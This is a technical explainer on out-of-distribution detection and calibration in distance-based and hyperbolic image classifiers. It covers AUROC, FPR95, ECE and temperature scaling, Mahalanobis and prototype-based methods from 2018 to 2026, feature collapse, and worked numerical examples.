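# Distance-based and hyperbolic classifiers for out-of-distribution detection, and their calibration

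## What OOD detection and calibration measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier does not come from the source that supplied its training data. Calibration is how closely the probabilities the classifier attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, if a network is trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal, OOD detection should flag a picture of a lorry. When the network labels an ordinary photograph of a cat, good calibration lets a user judge from the attached probability how far to trust the label.

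Both properties matter for distance-based image classifiers, which assign an input to the class with the nearest reference point and treat an input far from every reference point as unfamiliar. Some of them do this in hyperbolic space, a negatively curved space where distances grow quickly towards the edge. A preprint from April 2026 claims that strong separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs comes with overconfident predictions on the familiar ones. Judging that claim requires two measurements, which people often confuse.

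### From an image to a decision

A neural classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A final step turns the embedding into K logits, one raw score $z_k$ for each of the K classes, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability is the confidence of the prediction. An ordinary network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the embedding's components, while a distance-based classifier computes the logits from the distances between the embedding and the prototypes, the points that represent the classes.

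An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In image benchmarks, an OOD input usually belongs to a class absent from training. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes (a wolf, for a network trained on dogs), while far-OOD inputs clearly do not (a house number). A detector reduces the network's computations to a single number, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. It classifies inputs on one side of the threshold as ID and flags the rest as OOD.

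The simplest OOD score is the confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it after observing that correctly classified inputs tend to receive a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD ones. In this role it goes by the name of maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)}}$$

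The right-hand form makes plain that MSP depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Add 5 to every logit and MSP stays where it was. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a replacement, keeps the overall level that MSP throws away:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Here T is a temperature, normally 1. High energy suggests that an input is OOD, so detectors usually use −E as the score. Like MSP, −E is higher for ID inputs. Adding 5 to every logit raises −E by 5 but leaves MSP unchanged. Liu and colleagues illustrated the difference between the two scores with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number from the SVHN dataset had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Distance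 to the nearest prototype is another possible score.

### Measuring detection: AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector's score correctly ranks a randomly chosen ID input against a randomly chosen OOD input, with a tie counting as half. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

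FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

FPR95 measures performance at a single operating point, while AUROC averages over all of them, so the same change can affect them very differently. On the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD datasets, but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On SVHN, energy improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but worsened AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%.

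Such figures also depend heavily on which OOD inputs the experimenter picked, so an AUROC means little unless the OOD dataset is reported with it. In an early example, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and used MSP to detect words from other sources. AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

### Measuring calibration: ECE, NLL and temperature scaling

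A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, exactly a share p is right. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Nobody can check this exactly, since confidence is continuous and data are finite, so Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used an approximation that became standard, the expected calibration error (ECE). Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, sort the n predictions on ID test data into the bins by confidence, and compute

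$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average confidence. Overconfidence means that confidence exceeds accuracy, underconfidence the reverse.

A second measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), needs no bins. It is the sum, over all inputs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. A probability of 0.98 on the true class adds 0.02 to the sum, and a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, so confident mistakes raise NLL sharply. NLL is the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. Unlike ECE, it measures calibration and accuracy together.

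Temperature scaling adjusts calibration after training by dividing every logit by a single number T before the softmax or, equivalently, multiplying every logit by a scale factor γ = 1/T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, towards 1/K each in the limit, and a T below 1 sharpens them, towards a confidence of 1. Guo and colleagues picked the T that minimises NLL on held-out ID data. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

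In 2017, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet, a standard image network, from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). On CIFAR-10, it reduced the same architecture's ECE from 4.6% to 0.83%. Temperature scaling has only one parameter. A method with a full matrix of parameters overfitted and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling has remained the default, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common approach, with T set by minimising either NLL or ECE.

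### A worked example

Take a ten-class network and ten ID test images, with invented numbers:

| ID image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Five OOD images receive confidences of 0.88, 0.70, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40.

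With MSP as the score, the numbers of ID images that score higher than each of the five OOD images are 5, 7, 9, 9 and 10. That makes 40 correctly ordered pairs out of 50, so AUROC is 0.80. For FPR95, accepting 95% of only ten ID images means accepting all ten. This lowers the threshold to 0.46, at which four of the five OOD images pass, so FPR95 is 80%. If the lowest-scoring ID image were rejected, the threshold would rise to 0.58 and only two OOD images would pass. In a small sample, a single low-scoring ID image can therefore change FPR95 substantially.

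For ECE, use five bins of width 0.2. Three of them contain predictions:

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The sum is 0.09, an ECE of 9%. Every bin errs towards overconfidence. The OOD images played no part in the calculation.

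### Neither measure constrains the other

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. Squaring all fifteen confidences in the example keeps AUROC at 0.80 but raises ECE from 0.09 to 0.13, because confidence is now lower than accuracy in some bins. ECE depends on the confidence values themselves and is calculated without the OOD inputs.

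A classifier can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a network gives every ID image a confidence of 0.99 but classifies only 60% of them correctly, and gives every OOD image a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every ID image gets higher confidence than every OOD image, but its ECE is 0.39. Suppose another network gives every ID image a confidence of 0.80, classifies 80% of them correctly, and gives every OOD image 0.95. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its AUROC is also 0, the worst possible value, because every OOD image gets higher confidence than every ID image.

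Real networks show a milder version of the first case. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high a probability for images that contain no digit. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits scored even higher.

There could still be an empirical link between detection and calibration. Both measures start from the same logits, and some feature of training could improve detection while worsening calibration. But the link would have to come from how people build and train these networks, and establishing it would require calibration data as well as AUROC data.

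Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion between the two measures. In calibration, "overconfidence" refers only to ID inputs. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) uses the word for confidence that grows as inputs move away from the ID data, which can happen even in a network with an ECE of zero. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on novelty detection, calls a classifier's confidence well calibrated if it is low on both OOD inputs and errors, so the term covers both measures.

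### What temperature does to each score

Temperature scaling changes ECE by design. Whether it also changes AUROC depends on which score the detector uses.

Temperature scaling never changes how some scores rank inputs. Dividing all distances by the same positive temperature T preserves the ranking by distance to the nearest prototype, and a detector that uses the distances directly does not involve T at all. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that rankings by the largest logit and by the gap between the top two logits are also unchanged.

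Changing the temperature T can change how MSP ranks inputs when there are three or more classes. MSP then depends on the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and T changes how much each gap counts. At low T the smallest gap dominates, so the ranking approaches the ranking by the difference between the top two logits. At high T all the gaps count about equally, so the ranking approaches the ranking by the difference between the top logit and the average logit. With two classes there is only one gap, and MSP always increases with it, so T cannot change the ranking.

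*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so only the second class is close to the top one. Image B has 0.40 for the top class and 0.20 for each of the other three. Image C has 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06.

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | MSP of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
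| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

If A were an ID image and B an OOD image, MSP would order them correctly at T = 1 and wrongly at T = 0.3.

It is less clear how much reordering by temperature matters in practice. The evidence comes mostly from selective classification, where a model abstains on inputs it would probably get wrong, so it concerns misclassification detection rather than OOD detection. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing accuracy, and that no scale is canonical. But Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and they conclude that this kind of repair rarely reorders predictions. *Cross-Entropy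 Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models with larger logits ranked their right answers above their wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.84, against 0.82 to 0.83 for models with smaller logits. The difference is small, and the models also differed in their training objective, so logit scale may not be the cause. Reordering by temperature seems to be a real but usually minor effect, though it is worth checking when comparing MSP results across differently scaled networks.

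Changing T can change how energy ranks inputs, even with two classes. Take one input with logits (5, 0) and another with (4.5, 4.5). At T = 1 their negative energies are 5.01 and 5.19, so the second scores as more in-distribution. At T = 0.5 they are 5.00 and 4.85, so the first does. As T falls, −E approaches the largest logit. As T grows, the ranking approaches the ranking by average logit. The average is a poor guide because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so cross-entropy training does little to constrain the average. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that raising T from 1 towards 1000 made the energies of ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. They recommended leaving T at 1. The T in the energy score can differ from the T that calibrates the probabilities.

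### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on the bins. In the worked example, using ten bins instead of five raises the ECE of the same ten predictions from 0.09 to 0.294. Ten predictions are very few, but the problem persists at realistic sizes. Overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel inside a wide bin, which makes the error look too small. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, note that a model can have zero error under one binning and a sizeable error under another. Narrow bins make the observed accuracy noisy, and the absolute value turns noise in either direction into error, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE. Two ECE values are comparable only if the number of bins and the size of the test set are at least similar.

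The absolute value also hides the direction of the error. An ECE of 9% could reflect overconfidence, underconfidence or a mix of both, which is a serious limitation when ECE is used to support a claim about overconfidence. Without the absolute value, the weighted gaps add up to average confidence minus accuracy, which gives only the net direction. In the example, this is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09, the same as the five-bin ECE, so all of the error measured with five bins is overconfidence. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.294 but the net is still 0.09, so the error consists of 0.192 of overconfidence and 0.102 of underconfidence. Readers can make this comparison if a paper reports ECE, average confidence and accuracy on the same test set, but not if it reports ECE alone.

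*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins and splits it exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence. The method fits a recalibration function, which maps each stated probability to a corrected one, on four fifths of the test data and applies it to the remaining fifth. It uses only the direction of each correction. Outcomes are scored 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When the corrected value is below the stated confidence, the method records confidence minus outcome, and the sum of these terms divided by the total number of predictions estimates overconfidence. When the corrected value is above the confidence, it records outcome minus confidence, which gives underconfidence in the same way. The total calibration error is the sum of the two. A poor recalibration function gets the direction wrong more often, which on average can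 only lower the estimate, so V-ECE errs on the low side, whereas binned ECE tends to err on the high side.

To test the estimator, Berta and colleagues took 176 real two-class classifiers and redrew their labels from a fitted model, so that the true calibration error was known. The median V-ECE estimate was 0.84 times the true error, compared with 1.33 times for binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins. With more than two classes, V-ECE estimates were only about 0.7 times the full multiclass error, though still better than the alternatives. Some older estimators were better at ranking two-class models by calibration, because an upward bias shared by all models does not change their order.

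The benchmark covers classifiers for tabular data, not images. There is less evidence for the split into overconfidence and underconfidence than for the total. Berta and colleagues demonstrate the split on synthetic two-class data in three scenarios (all overconfident, all underconfident, and mixed), and it recovered the right pattern in each. For a classifier with many classes, the split applies to the predicted class against all the rest, which is what a claim of overconfident predictions refers to.

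## Distance to a class prototype as classifier and as detector

An image classifier can use a distance in two ways. It can compute its class probabilities from the distance, in which case the network learns its embedding with that distance in place. Alternatively, a detector can use the distance to flag OOD inputs to an already trained network, without changing the network's labels or probabilities. Most published work on distance-based OOD detection is about the second use, where a high AUROC for the detector does not show whether the network is well calibrated.

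### Classifying by distance

The logit of a distance-based classifier is usually the negative squared distance between the embedding $e$ and the class prototype $\mu_k$:

$$z_k = -\gamma\,\lVert e - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \gamma\left(-\lVert e\rVert^2 + 2\,\mu_k\cdot e - \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2\right)$$

The term $-\lVert e\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving only terms linear in $e$. The probabilities are therefore those of an ordinary linear classifier, and they do not measure how far the embedding lies from the prototypes as a group.

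With prototypes at 0 and 4 on a line and γ = 1, an embedding at 0 has squared distances of 0 and 16 and a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.9999999. An embedding at −10 has squared distances of 100 and 196, and its MSP is even closer to 1. The distance to the nearest prototype (0 against 10) identifies the second embedding as unusual, while MSP ranks it as the more familiar of the two. Using a distance-based classifier therefore still requires choosing an OOD score, and MSP discards the absolute distance that motivated the design.

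Many recent methods divide each embedding by its length, which puts it on a sphere of radius 1. There the squared distance between an embedding $z$ and a prototype is $2 - 2\,z\cdot\mu_k$, so the nearest prototype is the one that points in the most similar direction. The usual probability model is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of the Gaussian, whose density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot z)$. If all classes are equally common and share one κ, the probability of class k is

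$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\mu_k\cdot z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j\cdot z/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 1/\kappa$$

so τ acts as a temperature. No squared distance on this sphere can exceed 4, which limits how far away an unfamiliar input can land. Hyperbolic classifiers use a space without that limit.

### The Mahalanobis score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the best-known detector based on distance to a class prototype. It requires a trained classifier and its training images, but no retraining.

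1. Run the training images through the network and average the embeddings $f(x)$ of each class c, which gives a class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from every training embedding the mean of its class, pool the remainders of all classes, and compute one shared covariance matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

3. For a test image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest, with a minus sign so that ID images score higher:

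$$M(x) = -\min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where embeddings normally vary less. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated components, with variances of 4 and 0.25 around the class means. A deviation of 2 along the first component adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, and the same deviation along the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

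If every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues therefore suggested that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians, which would justify using distance to the class means. Softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussians, since other distributions produce them too, but there was some empirical support: labelling each image by its nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The same distance could therefore both classify images and detect OOD inputs, though people working on OOD detection normally still use the softmax for the label.

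With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.92%, higher than MSP (89.88%) but lower than ODIN (96.65%), a detector that adjusts the softmax temperature and perturbs the input. Nudging each test image slightly in the direction that increases its Mahalanobis score and combining the scores of several layers with weights learned on validation images together raised the AUROC to 99.14%.

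### The nearest-neighbour score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its detector normalises the embeddings of all training images to length 1 and stores them. It normalises the test embedding $z^*$ in the same way and computes $r_k(z^*)$, the Euclidean distance from $z^*$ to its k-th nearest stored embedding. The image counts as ID if $r_k(z^*)$ is below a threshold.

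The k-th-nearest-neighbour score uses every training image as a reference point instead of class prototypes, so it can fit a class of any shape, including one that splits into separate clusters. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd or mislabelled training image from making an OOD input look in-distribution. However, the method has to store an embedding for every training image and search through them at test time.

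### Training for compact classes

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores work much better when the network has been trained to produce an embedding that suits them. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods with CIFAR-100 as ID and five far-OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 79.53% on an ordinary network and 86.64% on one trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. This combination of loss and score is called SSD+. KNN+, which uses the same training with the nearest-neighbour score, averaged 86.39%.

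CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, gives each class an explicit prototype on the sphere and minimises two terms. The compactness term pulls each image towards the prototype of its own class $y_i$:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)}$$

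The dispersion term pushes the K prototypes apart by penalising similarity between them:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)$$

The prototypes themselves are running averages of the embeddings of their class.

A single prototype represents a varied class poorly. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PALM, which assigns several prototypes to each class. PALM splits each image's membership among its class's prototypes. In the loss term that pulls images toward their prototypes, a weighted sum of exponentials over these prototypes replaces each single exponential. The second term pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The user has to choose the number of prototypes by hand, which Lu and colleagues list as a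 limitation.

Zou and colleagues prove that K prototypes on a sphere are maximally spread when every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(K−1). For a hundred classes that is −0.01, an angle of about 90.6 degrees, only slightly more than a right angle. The paper's method, DHE, computes this arrangement before training and keeps it fixed, whereas CIDER only approaches it by gradient descent. With the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100, DHE cut the average FPR95 from CIDER's 48.89% to 43.52% but raised AUROC only from 87.39% to 87.82%.

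### Results in 2026

Two methods let the number of prototypes vary by class. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu et al., 2026) introduces PID, which splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it are too scattered and deletes one that is too close to another class. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou et al., 2026) introduces APEX, which sets the number of prototypes for each class before training. It fits Gaussian mixtures to features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, and chooses the number of components for each class with a criterion that penalises complexity.

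APEX is meant to keep prototypes of different classes apart. In a PALM model with six prototypes for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, Peng, Zhou and colleagues found 55 prototypes that practically coincided with a prototype of another class, and they found none in APEX. The overlapping pairs in PALM included leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train.

The table gives results in per cent for a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-100 as ID. The far-OOD columns are averages over SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures. The near-OOD average covers four datasets, including CIFAR-10, which is also shown separately in the last column.

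| Method | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.27 | 83.57 | 72.28 | 76.30 |
| Energy | 82.55 | 70.72 | 74.93 | 70.50 |
| KNN+ | 86.14 | 60.22 | 79.04 | 75.91 |
| CIDER | 87.21 | 46.97 | 77.19 | 73.30 |
| PALM | 92.47 | 33.41 | 79.79 | 70.21 |
| PID | 93.93 | 25.27 | 80.01 | 67.71 |
| APEX | 93.90 | 27.70 | 81.01 | – |

Three of these averages are recalculated from the per-dataset results because the printed averages do not match them. The printed values are 74.62% for the far-OOD AUROC of MSP, in both papers, and 92.91% and 29.32% for APEX, in the APEX paper. PID and APEX are level on AUROC after the recalculation.

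The two papers share several authors and the same baseline numbers, so neither independently confirms the other. APEX also benefits from DINOv2, which the older methods did not use. PID's lead over PALM depends on one setting, the degree of scatter at which a prototype splits. FPR95 is 25.27% at the chosen value of 2.0, but 36.70% at 1.9 and 38.56% at 2.1, both worse than PALM. The differences are smaller on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, where the average AUROC is about 94.2% for APEX, 93.8% for PALM and 93.1% for CIDER (again recalculated from the individual datasets).

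PID and APEX use learned prototypes mostly to shape the embedding. At test time, PID discards them and computes the Mahalanobis distance to class means in a layer before the sphere that contained the prototypes. APEX does the same but divides each distance by a factor that reflects the quality of the class's prototypes. Both papers evaluate with AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, all of which measure detection, so the calibration of these networks remains unknown.

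### Where unfamiliar inputs land

All of these methods assume that an unfamiliar input lies far from every class. Zou and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem that the false positive rate of a distance-based score is proportional to the average distance of ID images from their prototype, divided by the average distance between prototypes. But both distances describe only ID images. The ratio doesn't include where OOD images lie, so a theorem of this form can't establish the assumption.

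The premise holds very well for some OOD data. PID separates SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 99.56%. But its FPR95 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, is 65.75%, so it mistakes about two thirds of the scenes for in-distribution images. Some of these scenes presumably fit CIFAR-100 classes such as forest, sea and bridge, even though they count as OOD.

Inputs that no person would confuse with the training data can still lie close to a class prototype. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests ImageNet classifiers with the Mahalanobis score on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet. A Swin transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%) had 31.3%. The paper traces the difference to the length of the embeddings, which in the Swin model varied far more, within and between classes, than Gaussians with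 a shared covariance would allow. The Mahalanobis distance largely tracked this length, so short embeddings scored as in-distribution whatever the image showed. An entirely black or single-coloured image activates the network weakly and produces a short embedding, so the detector often accepts it.

Normalising the embeddings to length 1 before computing the means and covariance improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and the best of them reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO. The detector had therefore missed out-of-distribution images because of how it measured distance, even though the embeddings contained the information needed to reject them.

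Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, which share a style but not their classes. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.91%, below MSP's 80.14%. To see why, they split the distance into contributions from separate directions of the embedding space. OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, the two were about equally far from the means, but those directions still contributed much of the total distance and obscured this difference.

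Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring class, so that directions carrying no information about class roughly cancel. This relative Mahalanobis distance reached 81.01%, less than one point above MSP. But on a large pre-trained vision transformer that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain score did best, reaching 94.42%, compared with 93.09% for the relative version and 92.30% for MSP.

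The 2026 results show the same weakness despite training for compactness. The ranking of methods nearly reverses in the last column of the table. MSP on an ordinary network is the best at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and PID, which does best on far-OOD data, is the worst.

PID's near-OOD average is respectable largely because of one dataset, a resized version of ImageNet on which it scores 96.00%. On a more carefully resized version, it scores 80.44%. Peng, Yu and colleagues credit the first figure to robustness against variations in style and texture, but it could equally reflect traces that the resizing left in the images. Over the other three datasets, the average AUROC is 77.1% for KNN+, 75.4% for PALM and 74.7% for PID (own arithmetic). These results cover only one ID dataset and one architecture, and no method detects CIFAR-10 well, but they are enough to reject the idea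 that more compact classes always mean better detection.

### Feature collapse

A better distance could fix the problem with the black images, but no distance can help if the network maps an OOD image to the same place as a training image, because every score computed from the embedding is then the same for both. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives this problem, which it and related papers call feature collapse, as a reason why distances in embedding space can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs.

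Ordinary training can lead to feature collapse, in which a network gives out-of-distribution inputs the same features as in-distribution ones. A network that has to tell red circles from red squares needs only the shape. If it discards colour, a blue square gets the same features as a red one. Test accuracy does not reveal this, because all the test images are red. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows the same problem with networks trained on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They classified equally well, so accuracy could not show which of them had collapsed.

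Compactness training may aggravate the problem. The pull term rewards a network for discarding features that vary within a class, and some of those features could distinguish a near-OOD image. This explanation would fit the CIFAR-10 column, though none of these papers tested it directly.

### DUQ and SNGP: preserving distances

Two methods from 2020 are designed to prevent collapse during training. Both are deterministic uncertainty methods, which estimate uncertainty from one pass through one network instead of averaging over many networks.

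DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) uses a distance both to classify and to detect. It keeps a centroid $c_k$ for each class, maps the embedding through a class-specific matrix $W_k$, and converts the distance into a value between 0 and 1:

$$K_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_k f(x) - c_k\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here n is the number of components of the centroid and σ sets the width of the kernel. DUQ predicts the class with the largest value and uses that value as its certainty. It has no softmax, so the values need not sum to one, and an input far from all centroids gets a value near zero for every class. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 4, DUQ would flag the embedding at −10 as out-of-distribution.

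SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. A large variance shrinks the logits, which lowers the confidence. Both methods change the probabilities as well as the OOD score, so they are relevant to calibration.

Neither output layer helps if the network has already merged familiar and unfamiliar inputs. DUQ and SNGP therefore constrain the layers before it, aiming for a two-sided (bi-Lipschitz) condition on any two inputs:

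$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing jumps in the embedding. DUQ encourages both properties with a gradient penalty, a loss term that penalises the network when its output changes too little or too much as the input changes. SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes spectral normalisation as requiring less computation than the gradient penalty.

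Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that $f(x) = x + g(x)$. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, it can cancel at most a share α of the original difference, and

$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.9, ten such layers guarantee only that distances shrink by at most a factor of ten billion and grow by at most a factor of about 613.

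Practice also departs from the theory. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most of this work gets better results with a limit above 1, where the proof no longer applies, and that downsampling layers merge images that differ only in fine detail. SNGP normalises the convolutions but not the batch normalisation layers between them, which rescale the activations. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation layers in trained networks can stretch distances up to about twelvefold.

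The constraint seems to help. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that it reduces collapse and attributes most of the effect to the residual connections. The alternative remedy of making the network reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. But standard ResNets already have residual connections, which leaves less for the special training to add. A more basic problem is that the constraint preserves distances between inputs, which for images are distances between pixel values. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change those values more than replacing a dog with a wolf in the same pose. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an open challenge for these methods.

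### Attraction and ranking

In *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested whether moving embeddings closer to the classes at test time improves detection. They froze a classifier and chose some normalised training embeddings of each class as anchors. A test embedding starts at rest and moves over the sphere under the anchors' combined attraction. The OOD score is the embedding's strongest affinity to any single class along the path, so movement can never lower an image's score.

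AUROC can still fall, because it measures how often an ID image scores higher than an OOD image. Suppose an ID image scores 0.60 and an OOD image scores 0.50. If the movement raises these scores to 0.65 and 0.70, both images look more familiar, but the OOD image now scores higher. Ignoring ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs that go from the wrong order to the right one, minus the share that go from right to wrong.

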